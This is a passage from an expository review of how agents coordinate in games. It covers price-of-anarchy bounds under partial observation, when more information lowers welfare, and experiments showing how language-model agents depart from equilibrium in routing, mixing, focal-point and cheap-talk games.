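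Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that a single missing link of this kind raises the best achievable price of anarchy from 1.58 to at least 2, however large the group. With more missing links, the marginal-contribution rule still keeps the price of anarchy at 2, as it does under full observation, as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other.

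The guarantee weakens when there are pairs of agents in which neither can see the other. A blind agent sees nobody, though others can see it, and an isolated agent can neither see nor be seen. Normal agents see everyone except the isolated ones. If *k* agents are blind or isolated and the rest are normal, no rule can achieve a price of anarchy below 1 + *k*. The marginal-contribution rule achieves 1 + *k* if at least one of the *k* agents is blind.

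For a group with one blind, one isolated and two normal agents, the best price of anarchy is therefore 3. It can't be lower because, if the blind agent can choose between tasks A and B, the isolated agent can choose between A and C, and the normal agents can do only A, all four agents can end up on A. If each task is worth 1, their welfare is then 1, when they could have done all three tasks for a welfare of 3. Singh and Brown cite earlier bounds for this group, including an upper bound of 6 and a lower bound of 2. They say in their introduction that the new result settles the best price at 2, but their theorem and the example above both give 3. Earlier work had already shown that the marginal-contribution rule achieves 3, so the new part is the proof that no other rule does better.

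When an agent can't see others, it helps if they can still see it. If *k* agents are isolated and at least two others are normal, the marginal-contribution rule has a price of anarchy of 2 + *k*, because the normal agents can't avoid work that the isolated agents are doing.

When agents' efforts reinforce one another, observing others doesn't change the best efficiency guarantee. Suppose four agents each have a private task worth 1 and share a common task worth 1 if one agent does it but 16 if all four do. Under any reward rule, everyone doing their private task is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to the common task would be alone there. Welfare is then 4 instead of 16, so the price of anarchy is at least 4. Singh and Brown show that rewarding each agent as if it were alone achieves the best possible price of anarchy for problems of this type on any observation network. As in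 the stag hunt, agents need to know what the others are about to do, and they can't learn that from seeing current actions.

### Typical losses, and groups that never settle

Equilibria as bad as the worst-case guarantee allows may be rare. Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, generated 18,000 random set-cover problems with two to six agents and two to nine tasks, using the marginal-contribution rule. The agents took turns switching to their best task until none could do better by switching. With full observation, they reached 98.5 per cent of the optimal welfare on average. The worst equilibrium of each problem averaged 95.2 per cent, and none fell below 51.5 per cent, compared with a guarantee of 50 per cent.

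Many of these problems were easy, often because there were more agents than tasks. In the 9,647 problems whose equilibria differed in welfare, agents taking turns averaged 97.2 per cent of the optimum, compared with 96.5 per cent for an equilibrium picked at random and 91.1 per cent for the worst equilibrium.

Wesley and Brown then removed observation links one at a time and had agents treat anyone they couldn't see as idle. In 3.9 per cent of the roughly 270,000 resulting problems, at least one order of moves left the group with half the optimal welfare or less. The problems were small and their values were random, so the figure may not hold in a real deployment.

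Some of the altered problems had no equilibrium in definite choices. Suppose three agents choose between two tasks of different value, and agent 1 sees only agent 3, agent 2 sees only agent 1, and agent 3 sees only agent 2. Each wants the better task unless the agent it sees is on it, so each wants the task that agent isn't doing. All three can't have this at once, so they keep switching. The price of anarchy doesn't measure how such a group performs. Singh and Brown leave these games out of their calculation, though such games can't arise when every agent is blind, isolated or normal.

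### Removing links on purpose

A designer who knows the tasks in advance can sometimes do better by removing links. *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (Collins, Hill and Brown, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing which links to keep under the marginal-contribution rule. The procedure requires that the agents can all do different tasks at once and that no agent has two options of equal value.

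1. Find an equilibrium in which every agent would lose by switching. In these problems, such an equilibrium always exists, and each agent has a task to itself.
2. For each agent, look for tasks that it could do and that are worth more than its own.
3. Let the agent see whoever is doing those tasks, and nobody else.

The agent now knows that every better option is taken. The chosen equilibrium becomes the only one, and removing any remaining link would destroy it. The network is the smallest for that equilibrium, but another equilibrium might need fewer links. The efficient outcome is quick to compute, and if the designer starts from it, the price of anarchy is 1.

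In one example, four tasks are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Every agent can do every task, except that agent 4 can't do the one worth 0.8. In the chosen equilibrium, agents 1 to 4 take the tasks in descending order of value, for a total of 3. Five one-way links are enough, compared with twelve for full observation.

Adding a sixth link, which lets agent 2 see agent 3, creates a second equilibrium. In it, agent 3 takes the task worth 0.8, and agent 2 sees this and takes the one worth 0.7. Agent 4 can't see agent 2, so it also takes the task worth 0.7, and nobody does the last task. Welfare falls to 2.4, and the price of anarchy rises from 1 to 1.25. With full observation the price of anarchy is 1 again, so the harm in this case comes from adding one link without the others.

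### Learning the best equilibrium from payoffs alone

The no-regret rules described earlier require agents to know what the others have done. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026), agents see only their own payoffs and don't know the game. They exchange short messages with neighbours over links that can change or fail. The method has two stages, starting with many phases of exploration.

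In each phase, every agent picks an action at random and mostly repeats it, occasionally trying others to compare payoffs. At the end of the phase, each agent produces one bit. If another action would have given it a noticeably higher payoff, the bit is 0 ("discontent"). Otherwise the bit is 1 ("content") with probability *ξ*^(*c* − *u*), where *u* is the agent's payoff, *c* is an upper limit on that payoff, and *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying these probabilities adds their exponents, so the chance that everyone is content depends on welfare, the sum of the payoffs. With *ξ* = 0.35, everyone is content about 2.9 times as often at an equilibrium with one more unit of welfare.

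The bits also have to reach everyone. Each agent keeps a table of everyone's bits from the last few phases, labelled by phase, and shares it with its current neighbours. It discards entries on which the tables conflict and takes a majority vote over the versions it has collected. For each of its actions, the agent counts how often everyone was content while it played that action. After the last phase, it settles on the action with the highest count.

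Kiremitci and Sayin prove that the total shortfall from the best equilibrium grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, apart from a loss proportional to how often agents try other actions within a phase. They assume that one equilibrium is strictly best, that phases are long enough for accurate estimates, and that each pair of agents has the same independent chance of a link in every phase.

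The test used one random game with seven agents and three actions each. Three of the 2,187 possible combinations of actions were equilibria, and none of them was the efficient outcome. The network was sparse, with some agents three or four links apart, and each link failed 10 per cent of the time. Over 50 runs of a million phases each, agents whose tables covered five phases came close to the results of a fully connected group. When the tables covered three phases, fewer than the number of links between some agents, learning was slower and more variable, but the group still approached the welfare of the best equilibrium.

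Each run took 250 million rounds. The guarantee holds only if every agent follows the algorithm, because an agent that preferred a different equilibrium could signal discontent whenever the group tried the best one.

### When more information lowers welfare

Agents with interests of their own can lose from better information even when it is accurate and free. Jack Hirshleifer gave the classic argument in 1971. Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, another's yields the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Before they know the weather, the farmers can agree to split the harvest, which guarantees each of them 50. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, whoever is going to have the crop will refuse. The total harvest is the same, but before the forecast each farmer faces an even chance of ending up with 100 or nothing. If a farmer's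 payoff is the square root of the amount they receive, the expected payoff falls from about 7.1 to 5.

The forecast does harm here because it arrives before the farmers agree to the contract and doesn't change what they should grow. If they could plant a different crop in response, the forecast might be worth more than the insurance it prevents.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 that public information can also do harm by attracting too much attention. In their model, each of many agents picks a number *a*ᵢ. It wants to be close to an unknown value *θ*, and also to be closer to the other agents' choices than the average agent is. Its payoff is

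−(1 − *r*)(*a*ᵢ − *θ*)² − *r*(*L*ᵢ − *L̄*),

where *L*ᵢ is the average squared distance between its choice and the others', *L̄* is the average of *L*ᵢ over all agents, and *r* is between 0 and 1. The second term cancels out over the whole group, so welfare depends only on how close the choices are to *θ*.

All agents see a public signal *y*, and each also sees a private signal *x*ᵢ. Their precisions, meaning one over the variance of the error, are *α* and *β*. In equilibrium, each agent chooses

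*a*ᵢ = (*αy* + *β*(1 − *r*)*x*ᵢ) / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)).

The most accurate choice would weight the two signals by *α* and *β*. Agents give their private signal too little weight because the public one also helps them predict what others will choose. The expected squared error is

(*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)²) / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*))²,

which rises with *α* whenever *α* < *β*(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1). More precise public information then lowers welfare. For example, let *r* = 3/4 and *β* = 1. Without useful public information, the expected squared error is 1. It rises to 1.33 when *α* = 1/8, returns to 1 when *α* = 1/2, and falls to 0.68 when *α* = 1.

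Lars Svensson objected in 2006 that the harmful range is implausible. The expression (1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1) is never more than 1/8, so a small improvement in public information can do harm only if that information is less than an eighth as precise as each agent's private information. Svensson thought a central bank's information, the main application at the time, was unlikely to be so imprecise. He added that public information as precise as private information is always better than none. Morris and Shin, with Hui Tong, replied that public information can do harm at higher precision if its errors are correlated with those in private information.

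The result also depends on coordination having no value to the group as a whole. If the agents' payoffs depended on *L*ᵢ without subtracting the average, everyone would gain from closer agreement, and more precise public information would always raise welfare.

### Separate conversations

Keeping one agent uninformed can also help the others coordinate. Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, cite a 1974 game of Aumann's in which every Nash equilibrium gives each of three agents a payoff of 1. If two of them secretly agree on one of two plans, and the third thinks both equally likely, the third's best response gives everyone 2. If the third knew they had picked the second plan, it could get 3 by changing its action, leaving the others with 1 and 0.

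Lee and colleagues apply this idea to congestion games by dividing agents into groups that can talk only among themselves. The agents choose among identical resources, and each extra user raises a resource's cost by at least as much as the previous user did. A group can agree on a plan only if the plan gives all members the same expected cost, no member would gain by breaking it, and no other plan would help some members without hurting others.

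Under these conditions, talk among everyone can end in deadlock. Suppose three agents share two resources, and a resource's cost to each user equals the number of users. The sensible plan puts two agents on one resource and one on the other, but the two who share would envy the third. If all three used the same resource, nobody would envy anyone, but each would want to switch to the other. Lee and colleagues assume that without talk, each agent is equally likely to choose either resource. All three then choose the same one a quarter of the time, and the average total cost is 6.

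If only agents 1 and 2 can talk, they agree to use different resources. Each thinks the third agent is equally likely to join either of them, so neither envies the other. The total cost is always 5, the minimum.

In general, the size of each group should be a multiple of the number of resources, with any leftover agents in a single smaller group. For example, seven agents with three resources could form groups of three, three and one. A group of four would deadlock, and two small leftover groups might crowd the same resource.

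The deadlock arises partly because an agreement has to name definite actions. The three agents could use the jointly controlled lottery described earlier to decide which of them gets a resource to itself. This would equalise their expected costs without splitting them into separate conversations. Separate groups also work less well if the agents know that one resource is better than another. If two agents were choosing between resources that differ in cost by 10 per cent, both would want the cheaper one, and whoever got the other would be envious. Separate groups still work if the agents know how costs vary but not which resource has which cost.

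## Do language-model agents play equilibria?

The results so far are about agents that satisfy certain assumptions, and language models may break any of them:

- *Fixed preferences.* Each agent pursues the stated payoffs throughout the game.
- *Best response.* Each agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it believes about the others.
- *Independent choices.* Without messages or a mediator, agents choose separately, and an agent that considers switching takes the others' strategies as given.
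- *Indifference to wording.* Only the payoffs and the information matter, not the labels, the order of the options or the phrasing.
- *Common knowledge of rationality.* Every agent is rational, knows that the others are, knows that they know it, and so on.

Few results need all five. The smoothness bounds need only low regret, while Rubinstein's argument about e-mail relies on many steps of reasoning about what the other agent will do. Games without messages between agents are the cleanest test, because no agent can be responding to what another agent told it.

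### Eight descriptions of the same traffic

Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model since replaced by newer ones, play the Braess routing game for 40 rounds. The prompt described earlier rounds in one of eight ways, which combine three choices. It contained either the full transcript, including the agent's own earlier answers, or a summary of the results. It listed either everyone's routes or only the agent's own. It reported either payoffs or regret, meaning how much more the agent could have earned in that round on the best route. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge.

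| What the history showed | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs and own routes | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret and everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret and own routes | 17.52 | 17.71 |

The equilibrium value is 18. Rapoport and colleagues' human participants averaged 14.82, and two standard no-regret algorithms averaged just under 14. GPT-4o was therefore either much further from equilibrium than people or closer to it, depending on how the prompt described past play. This shows that GPT-4o is sensitive to wording, although the prompt formats also differ in how much information they give the agent.

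Goodyear and colleagues suggest, from an informal reading of the agents' answers, that full transcripts led agents to consider only the latest round. Agents that saw everyone's routes tried to anticipate the others, and sometimes followed the crowd when they should have avoided it. Agents that were shown their regret could identify the bridge as the better choice from that figure alone, because in this game an agent on the bridge always has zero regret and an agent on another route always has a regret of at least 30. Near-equilibrium play when agents are shown their regret is therefore weak evidence that the model had worked out the game.

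Agents further from equilibrium can be better off. When all 18 drivers take the bridge, one who leaves it raises their own cost by 30 but lowers the cost of each of the other 17 by 10. Under the format that put the fewest agents on the bridge, an average of 4.74 took it, 6.38 took the upper route and 6.88 took the lower. Had every round matched those averages, the average cost would have been about 298, almost exactly the minimum, compared with 360 in equilibrium. The actual cost was higher because the numbers varied from round to round. Even so, agents with full transcripts generally earned more in this game than agents with summaries.

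They weren't cooperating, though. Erratic play lowers the drivers' average cost when the equilibrium is bad but raises it when the equilibrium is good, as in the version of the game that Goodyear and colleagues ran without the bridge. The equilibrium there is an even split at a cost of 300 each. With full transcripts, only about 15 per cent of the drivers took the quieter route, a split that costs them about 344 on average. With summaries, about 40 per cent took it, for an average of about 304, and regret was four to five times lower.

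*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives another example of sensitivity to format. Each agent's payoff depended on a price determined by the sum of everyone's actions. Agents learned to cooperate when they saw the individual actions, but played somewhat erratically when they saw only the sum. The sum is enough to work out the payoffs, but in a repeated game the individual actions also show who has stopped cooperating, so the agents may have lacked useful information as well as a familiar format.

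### Responding to an opponent

To best-respond, an agent has to consider what the other agent wants. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four open-weight models play all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. The models chose the action prescribed by game theory 71 to 89 per cent of the time. Like people, they did best when both players had a dominant action and worse as the equilibrium took more steps to find.

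Three old models, two versions of Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.1, behaved roughly like players who assume that the opponent chooses at random. GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, behaved like a player who responds to an opponent of that kind. In games with two equilibria, the three old models coordinated in only 17 to 33 per cent of pairings, compared with 44 to 56 per cent for GPT-OSS and 47 to 53 per cent for people. Random choices would reach one of the two equilibria half the time. Ferraz and colleagues could read from the models' internal activations which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but they couldn't do the same for the opponent's payoffs.

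*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a game that separates an agent's own incentives from its opponent's. Payoffs are in multiples of a base prize, with Row's listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other is indifferent. Row plays Top half the time whatever *k* is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*. Raising *k* should therefore change only Column's behaviour.

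It changed Row's behaviour greatly. At *k* = 8, the six models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, as did 96 per cent of people in an earlier experiment. As Column, GPT-6 Luna chose Left 23 per cent of the time. In equilibrium it would do so 12.5 per cent of the time, and the best reply to this Row player would be never to choose Left. As in the routing game, the mistakes raise welfare. When *k* = 8, Top and Left together give the players a total of 9, and every other outcome gives them 3. Two copies of Luna would reach the better outcome at least 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent in equilibrium, so the average total would be at least 4.3 instead of 3.4.

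Averages can also make a model look as if it is randomising when it isn't. At *k* = 2, both players should choose each action half the time, and on average Row did. But Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and the three commercial models each did so in at least 348 of 360. The average was one half only because Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that 25 models come close to the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. That finding is open to some doubt because the experiment also randomised the labels.

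Foster then removed the opponent and told the models what probability to give each option. None did this reliably, even when shown their earlier choices. A tool that returned a random number brought them close to the stated probabilities. Most could still be exploited in the game itself, since an agent with the tool still has to work out which probabilities to use. The jointly controlled lottery and many of the protocols that replace a mediator depend on random numbers nobody can predict. A designer who wants language-model agents to run these protocols should supply a random number generator.

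### Matching without talking

When several equilibria are equally good, the payoffs give agents no reason to prefer one, so sensitivity to wording becomes useful. Thomas Schelling observed that people in this position choose the option that stands out, now called a focal point.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main results concern open-weight models, most of which are out of date. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, the score is 1 for random choices and 5 for complete agreement.

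When asked to match a partner, people averaged 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Three Llama models, taken together, scored 2.24 and 2.50, and two Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. Mixing models from different families lowered agreement, and people did clearly better than these mixed groups on the Nottingham questions.

The models often chose differently from people. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people picked Florida, while the models tended to pick the first option listed. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the order, so two models that picked the first option matched only if their lists began with the same one. If all the lists had been in the same order, these models would have matched every time. When told to pick the option least like the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, which is in Canada. From a list of years, people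 favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. Asking the models to answer as people from Nottingham helped, raising the Llama and Qwen scores there to 2.66 and 2.31.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with some conflict of interest. Two players each assign every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, its owner earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Every full agreement is an efficient equilibrium, but the players may want different ones. Full agreement in all ten games would have earned a pair 104 in total. Pairs of people earned about 51, and pairs of a person and GPT-oss earned about 61. When a person played with a simple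 rule that gave each disc to the nearest player, the pair earned 66 or 76, depending on which side the rule played.

### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model with the same prompt sample their answers separately but from the same distribution, so anything in the prompt that sways one also sways the other. If both favour the option listed first and the order in their shared prompt varies, their choices are correlated, as if they had watched the same coin toss. As in Aumann's game, a public coin toss can help agents agree on an equilibrium, but it can't secretly give them different roles.

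Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* with 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city. In November 2025 they gave each request 50 times to each of 16 models, several of them already replaced by newer versions, and also tested 301 people. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
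|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

In theory, choosing a different option from a partner should be easier than choosing the same one. With *n* options, an agent that picks uniformly at random matches its partner with probability 1/*n*, whatever the partner does. But the agents must either randomise well or be unlike each other. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, two copies given that prompt would always match.

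The models adjusted their answers to the instructions. They answered "1" in 6 per cent of replies when asked for any positive number, but in 79 per cent when they had to match. When they had to differ, they often reasoned correctly that they needed an obscure answer, yet still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. These collision rates ranged from 11 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Having a model list many valid answers before picking one at random reduced collisions. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, also reduced them but made matching harder.

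In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was the same model. The paper scores the worst symmetric equilibrium as 0 and the efficient outcome as 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. Several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, when the players had to choose different actions.

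The two commercial models also scored highly in games where players must choose different actions. Identical agents with identical prompts can't do better in such a game than the symmetric equilibrium, in which they randomise uniformly. But the experiment assigned the copies the roles of Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models presumably used that difference to divide up the actions. This suggests that numbering agents is a simple way to reduce collisions.

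Small models did much worse when each side was a team of two or three agents. When each agent had three actions, nearly all the small models scored below the equilibrium in almost every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't run the two commercial models on the team games because of the cost.

Agents that try to predict each other can still fail to coordinate. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes identical agents that see the same scene and head for the same target when they should split up. An agent that tries to predict its copy finds that the copy is as uncertain as it is.

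An agent may also reason that its copy will make the same decision it does. Ferraz and colleagues cite 2026 work by Meulemans and others in which agents cooperate with similar agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for this reason. Such an agent doesn't take the other's strategy as given, so the usual test for a Nash equilibrium doesn't describe how it chooses.

### Fifty copies on two roads

Copies of a model can do serious damage when they share a resource. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. Travel time on a road rises from about 20 minutes when it is nearly empty to 100 when everyone uses it. An even split is an equilibrium, and each trip then takes 60 minutes. If every driver tossed a coin, the average would be only 60.8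 minutes.

The agents averaged 96 minutes when they knew only their own recent travel times. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed put, which left 48 on one road and 2 on the other. In the next round, most of the agents moved back. A daily report of both roads' times cut the average to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the quieter road cut it to 64.

Ezaki and colleagues then added one sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers would see it and switch. Nearly all the agents avoided the quieter road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, anyone on the crowded road could have cut their trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. This split is far from an equilibrium, yet it lasted all 100 rounds of an extended run. The game's price of anarchy is barely above 1, but these agents took almost 1.6 times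 as long as necessary.

Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some people usually followed the information and others usually did the opposite, which may have helped keep the roads balanced. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80.

The result depends on the model and its settings. The warning raised travel times by only 3 to 5 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, it averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even with the bare tip and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this crowding.

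Giving the copies different information could help. When 12 of the 50 agents got the tip and warning and the rest got the plain report, travel times were lower than when all 50 got the report or all 50 got the warning.

### Overreaction and slow learning

Agents can also fail to settle when they all want the same thing. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to make the sum equal a hidden target. After each round, everyone hears whether the sum was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much. Groups of 2 to 17 players had up to 15 rounds. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now superseded.

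Any set of numbers with the right sum is an efficient equilibrium, so the only difficulty is dividing up the correction. If three players hear that the sum is 30 too low and each adds 30, they overshoot by 60. On average, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of the error, while the models corrected about 139 per cent, overshooting the target.

Exact feedback helped people far more than it helped models. In groups of two or three, people needed 9.3 rounds when they heard only the direction of the error and 4.3 when they heard its size. With direction alone, small groups of models were faster than people, at 6.7 to 9.0 rounds, but with exact feedback they took 5.0 to 11.3.

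People also stabilised their groups by keeping the same number. In the large groups with exact feedback, 19 per cent of players did so for a whole game, which left fewer people to make the correction. No model ever did this. Human groups got faster over successive games, whereas most groups of models improved little or not at all. Maini and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to keep its number more often, so the models' tendency to change numbers isn't fixed.

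A study of repeated games by Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) found that language models did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where looking after oneself tends to work well. They coordinated poorly in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to match but prefer different outcomes. Both players could do well in that game by taking turns. Goodyear and colleagues note that GPT-4, one of the models in the study, was particularly unforgiving.

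*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result, with language-model agents coordinating no better than people or simple baselines in a game like El Farol.

### Are newer models closer to the textbook?

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models come closer than early ones to textbook self-interest. In Affonso's games that reward defection more than cooperation in the short run, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, and cooperation rose among Google's models, from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 71.5 per cent. Ferraz and colleagues also cite a broad evaluation by Bini and others (2026), in which newer or larger models were more rational on tasks about beliefs but less rational on tasks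 about preferences.

The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma helps separate two of the assumptions. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so an agent that cares only about its points should defect. If that is common knowledge, such agents have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last of ten rounds. Affonso can't tell whether it values cooperation for its own sake or didn't apply this reasoning.

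Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. This fits a self-interested agent that isn't sure its opponent is also self-interested. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt of this kind can sustain cooperation until near the end. The textbook prediction that players never cooperate therefore requires more than self-interest.

Self-interest also does not produce the other habits that equilibrium requires. The late-2026 models in Foster's experiment erred as Row by following their own payoffs closely. GPT-6 Luna crowded one road even though every agent on it could have saved time by leaving. Neither study tested the developers' largest models, which may do better.

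Equilibrium theory is likely to predict best when each agent has a dominant action and the model pursues the stated payoffs. If newer models do become more self-interested, the theory's pessimistic predictions for social dilemmas and the Braess game will become more accurate. Where agents have to randomise, spread out or choose among several equilibria, a forecast also needs to account for the model, the prompt and how many of the agents are copies. A designer who uses regret to check whether a price-of-anarchy bound applies to a particular group should repeat the check after changing the model or prompt format.

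## Does talk help language-model agents coordinate?

Language-model agents often fail to coordinate without communicating, even when they all want the same thing, but in a simple game, letting them talk first can almost completely solve the problem. Madmoun and Lahlou gave four open-weight models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all now superseded) the four-agent stag hunt described earlier, in which each agent gets 10 if all hunt stag and a hare hunter always gets 3. Without communication, none of them hunted stag. When each agent could broadcast one word before choosing, the rate of stag hunting rose to 96.7 per cent. "Stag" made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well, apparently because they don't name an action. Each group played three rounds, but Madmoun and Lahlou don't report how many groups they ran.

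Groups of two related pairs of models hunted stag 52.2 per cent of the time in silence and always did so after talking. The average payoffs given earlier, 17.9 in silence and 30.0 with talk, are evidently totals for the three rounds. If 52.2 per cent is the share of all choices that were stag, then all four agents hunted stag together in about 45 per cent of the silent rounds, and about 7 per cent of choices were failed attempts to hunt stag. Talk therefore helped mostly by moving groups out of the hare equilibrium, and much less by preventing mismatches.

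As noted earlier, this game is an easy test, because a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the others. The prompts may also have contributed. Agents that could send messages read an instruction to pick a word that would help them coordinate, while silent agents got no such hint. No group got the hint without the messages. (The next section covers the tests that El Mir and colleagues ran with restricted message networks and deceptive senders.)

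### Talk compared with lessons

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach agents to cooperate in a ten-round public goods game. In each round, four agents get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them, so an agent gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one it contributes. Agents can then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent takes three from the target.

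Some groups first played a series of simpler games. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a short lesson, which the experimenters added to the agents' later prompts. The models' weights didn't change. With about 30 groups in each condition, agents that completed the full series averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4 per cent less than the 211.7 that untrained agents earned. The content of the lessons seems to have lowered earnings, since groups that played the same games but got bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, averaged 251.1. The original lessons had recommended early defection because the agents had just played very short prisoner's dilemmas.

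Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that simple communication may be more reliable than this kind of training for coordination problems. However, communication succeeded in one game and the training failed in another. Allowing talk in the public goods game cut the average payoff by 31 per cent, from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, slightly more than the lessons did. Contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, so the loss must have come from punishment. Without punishment, agents contributing at those rates would have averaged about 258 tokens in silence and 285 with talk. Punishment therefore reduced the average payoff by about 73 tokens in silence and 158 with talk.

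Talk did better when the program multiplied the pot by four. A contributor then gets back exactly what it puts in, so cooperating costs nothing. Contributions rose from 55 to 100 per cent, and from 0 to 100 per cent among three OpenAI models of 2024. (The payoffs for this version are puzzling. Ten rounds of full contribution should earn each agent 800 tokens before any punishment, but the reported average is 480.)

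### Steadier play from small models

Talk can also steady agents that would otherwise keep changing their actions. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired copies of small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) to play ten rounds of one of four two-player games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift (a version of Chicken), and Harmony, where action A is best for each player whatever the other does. Each game had six framings, such as a business deal or a team project. In half the pairs, both agents sent one sentence before every round, and each read the other's before choosing. Each combination of model, game, framing and condition had 100 pairs, for a total of 19,200 repeated games.

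On average, agents changed their action between adjacent rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without talk and 18.9 per cent with it. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, talk significantly reduced switching in 71 and increased it in five, all with social or team framings. Results differed widely between models. In the table, payoffs are per agent per round, and efficient play would earn 4.

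| Model | Switching in silence | Switching with talk | Payoff in silence | Payoff with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 2.16 | 3.76 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 2.22 | 3.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 3.55 | 3.67 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 3.43 | 3.49 |

The silent Qwen and Granite agents can't have been randomising independently, because 92 per cent of Qwen agents and 83 per cent of Granite agents switched choices at every opportunity. An agent that independently picks A with the same probability *p* in every round switches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/2. A higher rate means that each choice depends on the one before. Qwen agents played A about half the time overall, so their average alone would have looked like coin-tossing.

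In Harmony, both Qwen agents switched actions every round in 591 of 600 silent pairs. In nearly three-quarters of those pairs, they chose the same action as each other, so instead of taking turns they got the best outcome in one round and the worst in the next. Lorè and colleagues suggest that a model may avoid repeating the last action it wrote. They didn't vary how the prompt presented earlier rounds, although this presentation made a large difference in Goodyear and colleagues' routing game.

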